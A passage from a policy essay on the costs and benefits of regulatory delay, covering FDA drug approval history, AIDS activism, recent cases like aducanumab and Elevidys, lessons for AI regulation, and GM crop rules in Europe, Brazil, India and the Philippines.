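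The new evidence took years to collect. One manufacturer, Parke-Davis, submitted 430 pages for a drug it launched in 1958. It submitted 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. These were very different drugs, so the law does not explain all of the growth, but approval did become slower and more expensive.

### What patients missed

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, looked for the forgone benefits in Britain. He assumed that British and American regulation had been much more alike before 1962. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, Wardell (1973) compared the drugs that reached each country from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries on different dates, about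 twice as many reached Britain first as reached the United States first. The lag was greatest for heart, lung and stomach drugs, diuretics and antibacterials.

A count of this kind does not show whether the missing drugs were any good. Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, concluded that Britain had gained on balance. New drugs had poisoned more people there than in the United States, but they accounted for a very small part of all harm from medicines, and the older drugs that patients would otherwise have taken had side effects too. Wardell acknowledged that there were few methods or data for measuring benefit, so his conclusion was more an expert's judgement than a calculation. He attributed the gain to easier approval combined with stricter monitoring after a drug went on sale, so his work is better evidence for conditional approval than for simply letting more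 drugs through.

Also in 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to express the costs and benefits of the 1962 law in dollars. As Seidman explains, Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated advertising before 1962 had led doctors to prescribe useless drugs, they should have learned from experience, and demand for a typical new drug should have fallen after its launch. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that the law had little waste to prevent. He then found that initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962 than before. He counted this as a loss to consumers because he believed the law's restrictions on advertising kept doctors from hearing about good drugs. He also found that fewer new drugs appeared and that weaker competition raised the price of existing ones.

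He estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million through the loss of new drugs and information and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was $250–350 million a year. For safety, he compared the cost of an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the cost of delaying major advances. Seidman called this part highly speculative, because nobody knew how often either would happen or what dollar value to put on a death.

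The main estimate depends on doctors noticing when a drug does nothing, and Seidman's description of the market gives reason to doubt that they did. Doctors neither took the drugs nor paid for them, could learn little from their own patients without a controlled experiment, and got much of their information from the manufacturers. Steady demand might mean that the drugs worked, or that nobody had found out that they didn't. More direct evidence comes from the FDA, which, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed the drugs it had allowed on safety grounds alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. That suggests more waste than Peltzman inferred, although a count of products does not measure how often doctors prescribed them.

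Defenders of the law also argued that innovation had slowed because chemists had already made the easy discoveries. If that were the whole explanation, innovation should have slowed just as much in Britain. Later work that used Britain as a control found that research productivity fell in both countries but further in the United States, so the law probably explains part of the American decline.

*The drug lag*, a comparison covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain was still ahead of the United States by 1.9 years on average, and that the gap did not narrow between the first half of the period and the second. Britain led by 5.1 years in respiratory drugs and 2.9 years in cancer drugs, but by only 0.8 years in drugs against infections. Americans waited longer than the British for useful medicines for a quarter of a century, and although specialists published the figures, the public did not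 revolt.

### AIDS and the identified patient

Most people who would have benefited from an unapproved heart drug in 1975 never knew it, but people with AIDS in the late 1980s knew they were dying, knew one another and knew which drugs were in trials. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters, organised by the activist group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and the police arrested well over a hundred of them. Some carried cardboard tombstones blaming the agency for their deaths. The artist David Wojnarowicz wore a jacket with a written request to leave his body on the FDA's steps if he died of AIDS. In Schelling's terms, the potential victims of delay were now identified lives rather than statistical ones, and they were making the complaint themselves.

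AIDS patients also met the conditions for organising in Mancur Olson's theory of groups better than most consumers do. Each had an enormous stake, and many lived in a few neighbourhoods of a few cities where gay organisations already existed. They learned enough about trial design to tell the FDA which rules they wanted changed and how. The agency could learn much more from these specific requests than from a million people tapping a protest button.

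The agency had not been uniformly slow. It had approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in under four months in 1987, which fits Carpenter's model of how regulators treat the first treatment for a disease. Even so, it changed its rules considerably over the next few years:

- **Expanded access** let patients who could not join a trial take an experimental drug while the trial continued. From 1989 many people with AIDS got the drug ddI in this way.
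- **Accelerated approval**, which became a formal rule in 1992, let a company sell a drug for a serious disease on the strength of a surrogate endpoint, meaning a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For AIDS drugs this was a count of immune cells. The company then had to run further trials to confirm that patients really lived longer or felt better, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if they did not.
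- **User fees** came with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies paid the FDA to review their applications, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. These were six months for the most novel drugs and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. A deadline obliged the agency to reach a decision, but the decision could be a refusal.

The protesters deserve only part of the credit. The Reagan administration already wanted lighter regulation, and a task force under Vice President Bush had asked the FDA for faster procedures two months before the protest. The economist Mary Olson describes AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies as joint backers of the fee law, and estimates the gain in review speed at about 50%. Because patients and companies both wanted faster reviews, but for different reasons, the episode is hard to classify as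 either a correction by the public or a victory for industry.

Some activists later asked for more caution. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, whose founders came out of ACT UP, urged the FDA not to give accelerated approval to a new AIDS drug, saquinavir, until a larger trial had shown what it did for patients. They had realised that once everyone could get a drug, few people would join the trial needed to show whether it worked. Other activists were furious with them, and the FDA approved the drug in December 1995. The benefit of early access was easy to see from the start, but even well-informed patients gave little weight to what they lost by it until they had several years of experience with weak evidence.

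AIDS was an extreme case, but Carpenter's 2002 study of about 450 drugs that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000 found faster reviews for diseases with richer patient groups and more press coverage. This is a correlation, and diseases with rich patient groups may also attract better research, which would make their drugs easier to approve. Still, the pattern implies that a uniform rule can produce unequal delays, with people who have obscure diseases and no patient group waiting longest.

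### Did faster reviews save lives?

The fee law changed review times quickly enough for researchers to look for effects on health, and in 2008 several published conflicting findings.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used sales figures to estimate the value of earlier access. They put the gain at $7–20 billion for consumers and $7–11 billion for producers, and converted this to the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that were submitted under the law's first two terms and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They attributed all of these withdrawals to the law and assumed that the drugs had helped nobody. These assumptions put the loss at about 56,000 life-years at most, so the lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss.

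The comparison may still overstate the benefit of faster approval. Its estimate of harm includes only drugs that left the market, although drugs that stay on sale also hurt people. Its estimate of benefit is based on sales, so a popular drug that does little for patients counts as a large benefit. Critics found the same weakness in Peltzman's work.

Mary Olson counted the harm reported for 310 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001, as average review times fell from 31 months to under 17. Doctors and patients reported 96,751 serious reactions in the drugs' first two years on the market, including 17,797 deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A review that was ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths. Across all 310 drugs,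 an 11% increase would be roughly 2,000 reported deaths. The true number could be larger, because doctors report only some of the reactions they see, or smaller, because some reported deaths may not have been caused by the drug.

Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, examined much the same period and found no link between review time and serious reactions. The result seems to differ because Grabowski controlled for how long each drug had been on sale abroad before it reached the United States. Drugs with a shorter gap had more serious reactions, plausibly because side effects had not yet shown up in foreign patients. If so, a country that waits is safer partly because it learns from patients elsewhere, which would not work if every country waited.

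A reviewer who is about to miss a deadline may approve a drug with doubts unresolved. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as drugs approved at other times to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive the FDA's most serious type of warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise. FDA staff disputed the data at the time, and they also disputed a later analysis that Carpenter's group produced four years afterward. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the later analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or significant relationship. The agency's staff have an interest in that conclusion,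 but their criticisms are specific enough for others to check.

Together, these studies make it likely that the fee law did more good than harm, and fairly likely that it did some harm. They provide little evidence about whether even faster reviews would help. But the law did change America's position relative to Europe. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that the FDA had been first to approve 64% of the new drugs from 2001 to 2010 that were approved in both the United States and Europe. Since then, drug lags have more often affected Europeans.

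### Aducanumab and Elevidys

Biogen tested aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in two large trials with the same design. It stopped both in March 2019 because they looked likely to fail. When more data arrived, one trial showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other showed no benefit. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, mostly without symptoms. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted heavily against treating the successful trial as proof that the drug worked. But there had been no new Alzheimer's drug since 2003, and patient groups pressed hard for this one to be approved.

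In June 2021 the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency had not asked its advisers about using amyloid as a surrogate endpoint, and three of them resigned. Biogen, the manufacturer, had about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. It initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay only for patients in clinical trials, which in effect reimposed the condition the FDA had relaxed. Sales stayed low, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Congress also responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

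Aducanumab reached few patients, so nobody had to take it away from many people. A case closer to a real withdrawal is Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease gradually destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. In 2023 a senior FDA official, Peter Marks, overruled his own reviewers to approve Elevidys for children aged four and five. A larger trial then missed its main goal, but in 2024 Marks overruled the reviewers again to extend the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk.

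Two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure in 2025 after treatment with Sarepta's Elevidys. On 18 July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys, because a man had also died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy. Sarepta refused at first but agreed three days later. Families who wanted the treatment protested, because a boy who loses the ability to walk while he waits will not get it back. On 28 July the FDA said shipments could resume for boys who could still walk. Conservative commentators had also attacked Vinay Prasad, the official in charge, who left the agency on 29 July and returned less than two weeks later. In November the FDA limited the treatment to patients who can walk and added its most serious type of warning.

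This looks like the pattern Culpepper and Thelen's account would predict, in which an authority softens a withdrawal under pressure from people who rely on the product. But the deaths from Elevidys itself had occurred among patients who could not walk, so a partial return was also reasonable on the evidence. The final restriction was much narrower than the July request but stricter than the 2024 approval. Pressure may have changed the timing more than the outcome.

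### The agency in late 2026

The FDA's leadership has since become very unstable. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026, and his temporary replacement, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The White House had withdrawn its nominee for the permanent post in November, and Sara Brenner, a former official in the FDA's medical devices division, is now acting commissioner for the second time. Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The agency also had more than 1,000 vacancies in November, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

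Policy has also shifted. In July, Diamantas backed away from policies that Makary had announced in journal articles, according to *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In October, the agency issued a new plan for reviewing drugs for rare diseases. An analyst quoted by Jensen (2026), in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, hoped the plan would leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

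People still disagree about whether the FDA approves drugs too easily or rejects too many. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., says drug companies have used the fees they pay the agency to take over drug review and push for more approvals. Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014), a consumer publication on drug safety, put those fees at more than 60% of the agency's spending on drug review that year. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), an advocacy report against delay, replies that the FDA has become much more likely to reject applications over the past ten years, which is hard to reconcile with a takeover. But rejections also rise when companies submit weaker applications, so the rejection rate cannot show whether the agency's standards are too high or too low.

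Party politics and staff cuts, rather than patients' demands, explain much of the turmoil. But the turmoil weakens the agency's reputation as a steady judge, and in Carpenter's account a regulator's power depends on that reputation. When the agency gets a new head every few months, patients it has refused have more reason to hope that the next one will say yes.

### The argument that delay kills

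The main moral argument against precautionary rules for medicines is that if a drug will prevent 10,000 deaths a year, delaying it by a year lets 10,000 people die, even if no one can identify them. Econlib, an online economics library, cites Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from more dangerous sleeping pills during five years in which the British could get a safer one, nitrazepam. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* adds that other officials learned from the honours given to Kelsey that they would get no credit for saving lives by acting quickly. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, similarly complained in 1974 that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about approvals were too frequent to count.

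The arithmetic is correct for a drug already known to be good, but the regulator must decide before it knows whether a drug is good. Suppose ten drugs await approval, of which one prevents 10,000 deaths a year and the other nine do nothing except cause side effects. If each useless drug kills 500 people a year, releasing all ten a year early saves 10,000 lives and causes 4,500 deaths. If each kills 1,200, early release causes 10,800 deaths and does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but anyone who uses the argument needs estimates of both the lives saved and the deaths caused, and a list of successful drugs that arrived late provides only the first. Useless drugs can also kill without side effects, when patients take them instead of something that works.

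Delay also allows time to gather information, and the Treatment Action Group's worry about saquinavir applies here. If a company can sell a drug before finding out whether it works, it may never find out, and all later patients will be worse off. But some people who can't get an approved product use a worse one that nobody has checked, as with the older sleeping pills. A regulator who ignores this will overestimate the safety of refusing approval.

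Opponents of slowing AI make the same argument on a larger scale. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the argument more carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which concerns AI far more capable than people. He compares building such a system to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will otherwise die, mostly from ageing and disease. He finds that if only the interests of existing people count, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the chance of much longer lives. Under many assumptions, however, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, rather than imposing a long delay earlier on.

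Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and counting them would favour more caution. A dying patient who takes an experimental drug mainly risks their own life, which is partly why ACT UP's demand was persuasive. Someone who wants a powerful AI model released sooner is also accepting risks for other people, some of whom would not consent. The argument is also easy to apply too broadly. It is strong for an AI system that detects cancers and very weak for an assistant that books travel, so a company that uses it should be able to say which deaths its product would prevent.

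### What carries over to AI

The FDA has become the usual model for people who want AI companies to prove safety before release. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, called for an approval system of this kind in October 2026. But the FDA approves a fixed substance, at a stated dose, for a stated disease, after trials that measure an agreed endpoint such as survival. A general AI model has many uses, such as writing software, comforting lonely people and explaining chemistry, and its developer may change it next month. Regulators have always found it hard to oversee off-label use, in which doctors prescribe an approved drug for other diseases, and nearly all use of a general model is off-label.

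In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell see several ways in which approval rules would suit the most advanced models poorly: the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, the risks can spread beyond the user, and several companies may share in building and deploying one system. They do not rule out approval, and they expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to narrow these gaps. *Certified Safe*, which is more favourable to approval, also recommends that governments lay the groundwork before applying it to the most advanced models. A regulator that refused products before it had credible tests would struggle to explain to users what it was protecting them from.

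The analogy works better when a general model is used for a particular job. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the FDA was considering whether some medical devices built on generative AI should have to show competence in their intended clinical tasks. Utah similarly limits AI prescribing to a short list of drugs. If the task is narrow, an official can define success, compare the system with a human doctor and refuse permission for one use without taking the model away from everyone. Such a refusal forgoes a smaller benefit, and fewer people are likely to protest.

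Surrogate endpoints also have a close counterpart in AI. A developer can quickly measure how often a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in a test, just as Biogen could quickly measure amyloid. Neither measurement establishes what will happen to people. Conditional approval based on such tests could still be sensible, but the history of accelerated approval suggests that the regulator should make sure the follow-up study is running before release, while the company still needs approval. After release, the company has its revenue and users have the product, so both have less reason to want the study's results.

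Drug regulators also had decades to earn deference before patients organised against them. An AI authority would face organised users from its first refusal, and probably foreign rivals already selling the product. It could copy the FDA's deadlines, which tell impatient users when to expect a decision and make it harder for officials to delay a product by leaving an application pending. It would need enough reviewers to meet those deadlines. The FDA paid for the reviewers it needed by charging companies fees, and more than thirty years later critics still cite those fees as evidence that the companies control it.

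## Genetically modified crops: rules that lasted and rules that farmers broke

People with AIDS surrounded the FDA because they knew which drugs they were missing, but European shoppers have never staged a similar protest for genetically modified (GM) food. GM food comes from plants with genes that scientists inserted in a laboratory, usually so that the plants survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that eat them. American farmers have grown such crops on a large scale since 1996. Supporters have long argued that Europe's caution wastes money and, in the case of one crop, causes deaths, but the EU did not substantially loosen its approval rules until 2026, and then only for a newer technique. In Brazil and India, farmers broke similar rules within a few seasons and their governments gave way.

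### Mad cows and the halt in approvals

British ministers spent years telling the public that beef was safe despite mad cow disease (BSE). In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease, variant CJD, from infected cattle. It has killed 178 people in Britain. The first big shipments of American GM soy reached Europe in autumn 1996, mixed with ordinary soy, so shoppers could not easily avoid it.

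BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but people could name the officials who had wrongly allowed unsafe beef to be sold, and officials were now vouching for GM food, which was also unfamiliar. It is hard to say how much of the hostility to GM crops came from BSE. More than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997, before Austria had found a single case of BSE.

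The EU approved no new GM crop for more than five years after October 1998, although no law imposed a halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing, and applications went unanswered. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. The EU could therefore still refuse a crop if it gave scientific reasons, but it could not unduly delay the decision.

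By then approvals had resumed under a new system. The European Food Safety Authority, created in 2002, assesses the risks, and the Commission and national governments decide. In Schmidt and Wood's scheme, the EU was repairing its procedures after its results had failed. The authority has since judged dozens of GM crops to be as safe as ordinary ones. Governments rarely reach the required majority for or against a crop, so the Commission usually approves it for import. Ministers can then tell voters that they opposed it, while the Commission can say that it followed the science. There is little sign that the separate assessor made Europeans want GM food, but it let approvals continue without anyone taking much of the blame.

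The rules also spared many of the Europeans who would have fought them. Livestock farmers import tens of millions of tonnes of soy a year, most of it GM, and meat from animals that ate it needs no label. In 2011, when traces of unapproved GM crops were holding up feed shipments, the EU began to allow traces of up to 0.1%. But since 2015 governments have been able to ban the cultivation of GM crops on their own territory without giving a safety reason, and more than half have done so. Spain has not, and its farmers have grown insect-resistant maize since 1998 in areas where the corn borer, a caterpillar, is a serious pest.

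Romania's ban on GM soy lasted even though farmers already grew the crop. They planted well over 100,000 hectares of it in 2006 and had to stop when the country joined the EU the next year. Farmers complained, and many gave up soy, but the rule came with EU membership and farm subsidies, which no Romanian government was going to give up for soy.

### What shoppers had to miss

In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) suggested that Europeans rejected GM food because they saw no benefit in it. Regulators and companies had mostly assumed that people overestimated its dangers. In discussion groups in ten countries, people had asked why anyone should change food that was already wholesome and plentiful. To find out how common this view was, the researchers used the 1999 Eurobarometer, a regular EU opinion survey that had questioned about 1,000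 people in each of 17 countries. They sorted respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it endangered future generations.

| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Share of that group who would encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| Benefit, no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Risk, no benefit | 62% | 17% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |

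The figures exclude people who were neutral or had no answer, and are based on 4,524 respondents. The 62% is therefore a share of Europeans with definite views on both questions, and the share of all Europeans was probably lower.

Worry about risk made less difference to support for GM food among people who saw no benefit in it. Among those who strongly agreed that GM food brought benefits, the most worried scored about 0.7 points lower on support than the least worried. Among those who saw no benefit, the gap was about 0.3 points. Gaskell and colleagues concluded that many people stopped thinking about GM food once they saw no point in it, so reassurance about safety was largely irrelevant to them. Part of the difference may arise because people who see no benefit already give such low support that worry can hardly reduce it further. The researchers call their conclusion tentative because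 they formed it after seeing the data and did not separately measure how much each person cared about risks and benefits.

It is also unclear why people denied the benefits. Those who saw risk without benefit trusted government, industry and shops less than those who saw both. Someone who has stopped believing officials about beef may also stop believing companies about the advantages of a new tomato. Gaskell and colleagues report that 69% of Americans called GM food useful, against 46% of Europeans, and take this as a likely reason for the different reception. But American shoppers were eating much the same soy and maize that Europeans were refusing, with no obvious advantage to themselves, so their better opinion of GM food must have come from something other than what they found in the shops.

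British supermarkets provided a more direct test of demand for GM food. From 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, at a lower price per gram than the ordinary kind. It sold well for about two years. Then a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, newspapers took up the story, and by 1999 the shops had dropped the purée. Shoppers had accepted GM food for a small saving, but the saving was not enough to keep them buying it after the scare. Supermarkets across Europe also removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products at about this time, so a change in the law alone would not have brought the products back.

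Engineered medicines met much less resistance than engineered crops. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* compared seven uses of biotechnology and found that genetic tests and medicines were among the best regarded and food was the worst. The less useful people considered a technology, the more dangerous they thought it was. The insulin that Henry Miller's team reviewed at the FDA came from engineered bacteria, and European diabetics have injected such insulin since the 1980s. Opponents in Germany delayed a Frankfurt factory for it until 1998, but German patients used imported supplies in the meantime.

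This supports the idea that benefits matter, although insulin also differs from soy in other ways. The bacteria that make insulin stay in a steel tank, a doctor prescribes it, and nobody takes it unknowingly. Gaskell and colleagues compare GM food with mobile phones, which spread quickly despite frequent reports that they might damage the brain, but they concede that people choose to use phones.

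European opposition to GM food later became quieter, but it didn't turn into demand. The 2005 Eurobarometer on risk, analysed by Hohl and Gaskell (2008), surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 25 countries. Some 62% said they were worried about GM food when an interviewer named it, but fewer than one in ten raised it when asked an open question about dangers in food. Opponents still outnumbered supporters by about three to one in 2010. By 2019, about a quarter of Europeans listed GM ingredients among their main worries about food, and only 4% listed gene editing. The missing-benefit thesis explains this period fairly well, though it explains the lack of demand to lift the rules better than the strong feeling that produced them.

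### Farmers who planted first

In 1998 Brazil's biosafety commission cleared a soybean that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, but a consumer group and Greenpeace persuaded a court to block it. Argentina had approved the same soybean in 1996. Farmers in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, which borders Argentina, could see Argentine farmers controlling weeds with fewer and cheaper sprays, so they smuggled the seed in. Soybeans grown from saved seed keep the trait, so anyone with one harvest could save enough seed to plant the next and sell some to other farmers.

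By 2003 most of the state's soy was illegal. President Lula's party had opposed GM crops, but to enforce the ban his new government would have had to destroy a whole region's harvest. It let farmers sell that year's crop, then let them plant the seed they had saved. Both concessions were formally temporary, but each gave farmers another year to spread the seed, which made it harder to refuse them the next time. In March 2005 Congress passed a law that settled the matter in the farmers' favour.

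In October 2001, Indian officials discovered about 10,000 hectares of cotton in the state of Gujarat with an unapproved gene that kills bollworms, the caterpillars that eat cotton bolls. A local company, Navbharat, had passed the seed off as an ordinary hybrid, and many growers learned what they had planted only when bollworms ruined neighboring fields that year but not theirs. The national approval committee ordered the crop destroyed, but farmers resisted and the state government did not carry out the order. In March 2002, the committee approved similar cotton from Mahyco, the Indian partner of the American seed company Monsanto.

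The illegal planting probably mattered more in Brazil than in India. Mahyco's cotton had been in trials since 1998 and might have won approval in 2002 anyway, whereas a court order was blocking Brazilian soy. Companies did not have to mobilize their customers in either country. Mahyco had complained to the authorities about the Gujarat seed, since Navbharat paid it nothing, and Brazilian farmers later fought Monsanto in court over royalties. The farmers had tried the product, so their demand is harder to dismiss than taps on a protest button in Uber's app.

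Indian farmers who planted the modified cotton were largely right about its short-term benefit. The economists Jonas Kathage and Matin Qaim followed several hundred farm households from 2002 to 2008 and estimated that the added gene raised yields by 24% and profits from cotton by 50%. The farmers were less able to foresee the later problems. By the mid-2010s the pink bollworm had become resistant to the cotton's toxins, and K. R. Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone reported in 2020 that farmers were spending more on insecticide than before the modified cotton arrived. Kranthi and Stone also credited much of the earlier rise in yields to fertiliser and other changes. Regulators had tried to slow resistance by requiring farmers to plant a strip of ordinary cotton beside the new kind, but few did, and sellers of illegal seed had no reason to ask them to. When users evade a rule, regulators also lose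 the means to impose conditions and to learn what the product does.

Indian governments have not always given in to farmers. Unapproved weedkiller-tolerant cotton spread through several states in the late 2010s, and in 2019 farmers in Maharashtra planted it openly in protest, but this time the authorities did not legalise it. In 2010 the environment minister also blocked an insect-resistant eggplant that the approval committee had cleared, though farmers had no existing crop of it to defend.

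### Golden Rice

Golden Rice has added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries, mostly where families eat little besides rice or another staple. Researchers announced the first version around 2000 and offered the technology free to poor farmers. Opponents, the best known of which was Greenpeace, said that it would not work, that vitamin capsules and better diets were preferable, and that companies wanted to use it to win acceptance for other GM crops.

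Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated how many healthy life years India lost because of the delay. They assumed that farmers could have had the rice from 2002 and that it would have saved about 204,000 healthy life years annually, the figure from the pessimistic scenario in an earlier study. The loss comes to about 2 million over ten years, or 1.4 million with later years discounted at 3%. A healthy life year can be a year of life saved or a larger number of years free of blindness or illness, so the figure is not a count of deaths.

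They then asked how large the government's fears must have been to justify waiting. Let N be the value of introducing the rice apart from those fears, and G the cost the government fears. Introducing it now is worth N − G. Waiting brings information at an average rate h per year, and with probability q the information shows that the fear was baseless, after which the government goes ahead. If μ is the discount rate, waiting is worth

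q × N × h / (μ + h).

With N at $2.76 billion, q at one half, an average wait of ten years (h = 0.1) and μ at about 3%, waiting is worth about $1.07 billion. The government should therefore wait only if G is above $1.70 billion, roughly 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman call this the economic power of the opposition. The model also implies that a fear matters more when an answer seems close, so opponents gain most by raising new doubts shortly before a decision.

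The $1.70 billion is an inference about what officials must have feared, and it holds only if the model describes their reasoning correctly and the rice was ready for approval. Its readiness is doubtful. The rice of 2002 was a prototype with 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, compared with up to 35 in later versions, and breeders then struggled to put the trait into varieties that farmers would want. The article also relies on a feeding trial with Chinese children. The journal that published the trial retracted it in 2015 over ethical failings rather than false data.

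Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Because authorities approve each inserted gene separately, developers had to choose one version early and cross it slowly into local varieties instead of trying many in parallel. This is a fair point, and it means that no one can cleanly separate technical delay from regulatory delay. But the figure of 1.4 million life years therefore covers losses from the whole process, and opponents are responsible for only part of them.

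Golden Rice might also not have reached the children who needed it. According to Glover, Kim and Stone (2020), in *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory*, many of the families at risk do not grow rice or are unlikely to adopt the varieties that carry the trait. WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), a university summary of research with more than 115 farmers in the Philippines, adds that even after approval, some company would have to produce seed in quantity. Farmers also have less incentive to plant Golden Rice than insect-resistant cotton, which raises the grower's income, because the rice provides a vitamin to other people's children and may yield less.

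Campaigners dropped most of these qualifications. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used the life-years figure to assign blame. Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity* estimated that about eight million children worldwide had died of vitamin A deficiency over 12 years, and asked whether opponents were partly responsible. Even on Wesseler and Zilberman's assumptions, the rice would prevent only about 9% of the 2.3 million healthy life years India loses to the deficiency each year. The true loss from delay is probably well below their estimate, but if the rice had reached even a small share of the children at risk, it would have saved some from blindness or death.

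The Philippines went furthest towards using it. The government permitted commercial growing in July 2021, according to PhilRice, the state rice institute that developed the local varieties, and planting began on a small scale. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the permit in a case brought by Greenpeace and other groups, including a network of farmers and scientists. The judges relied on the precautionary principle, citing conflicting scientific views about risk. They also found that no agency was independently monitoring the crop, although the rules required it and the permits no longer expired. The local committee that endorsed the field trial had also lacked the required elected official. One member held elected office in her village, but she had signed as president of a federation of rural clubs, and the court held that substantial compliance was not enough.

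The court also stopped new applications for any GM crop until the agencies showed how they would monitor such crops. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the court modified its decision in August 2024 and that the Supreme Court was still reviewing PhilRice's appeal in December 2025. The wider freeze has evidently ended. *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), from ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology, reports that the government approved another engineered rice, high in iron and zinc, for commercial growing in April 2026. The same article describes a seminar on such crops that ISAAA and a seed and pesticide industry association held for Philippine judges.

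Filipino farmers have grown insect-resistant maize since the early 2000s, and the court case did not affect it. The two crops it stopped, Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant, had almost no growers to defend them. Few families had eaten Golden Rice, and a child who goes blind without it will not know that a court was involved. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) summarises a survey of 333 Filipino adults in which those who trusted they could find the rice in shops were more willing to eat it. The survey is weak evidence about behaviour, but it fits a product that most people have never had and so would not miss.

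### Europe's exception for gene editing

Newer techniques can change a plant's own genes without leaving DNA from another species in it. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way were still GM organisms and needed the same approval. The EU changed the law in 2026. National governments adopted the text in April, and Parliament completed the adoption by approving it without amendment on 17 June, as the Council of the EU (2026) explains. The law entered into force on 16 July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), though most of it applies only from 2028.

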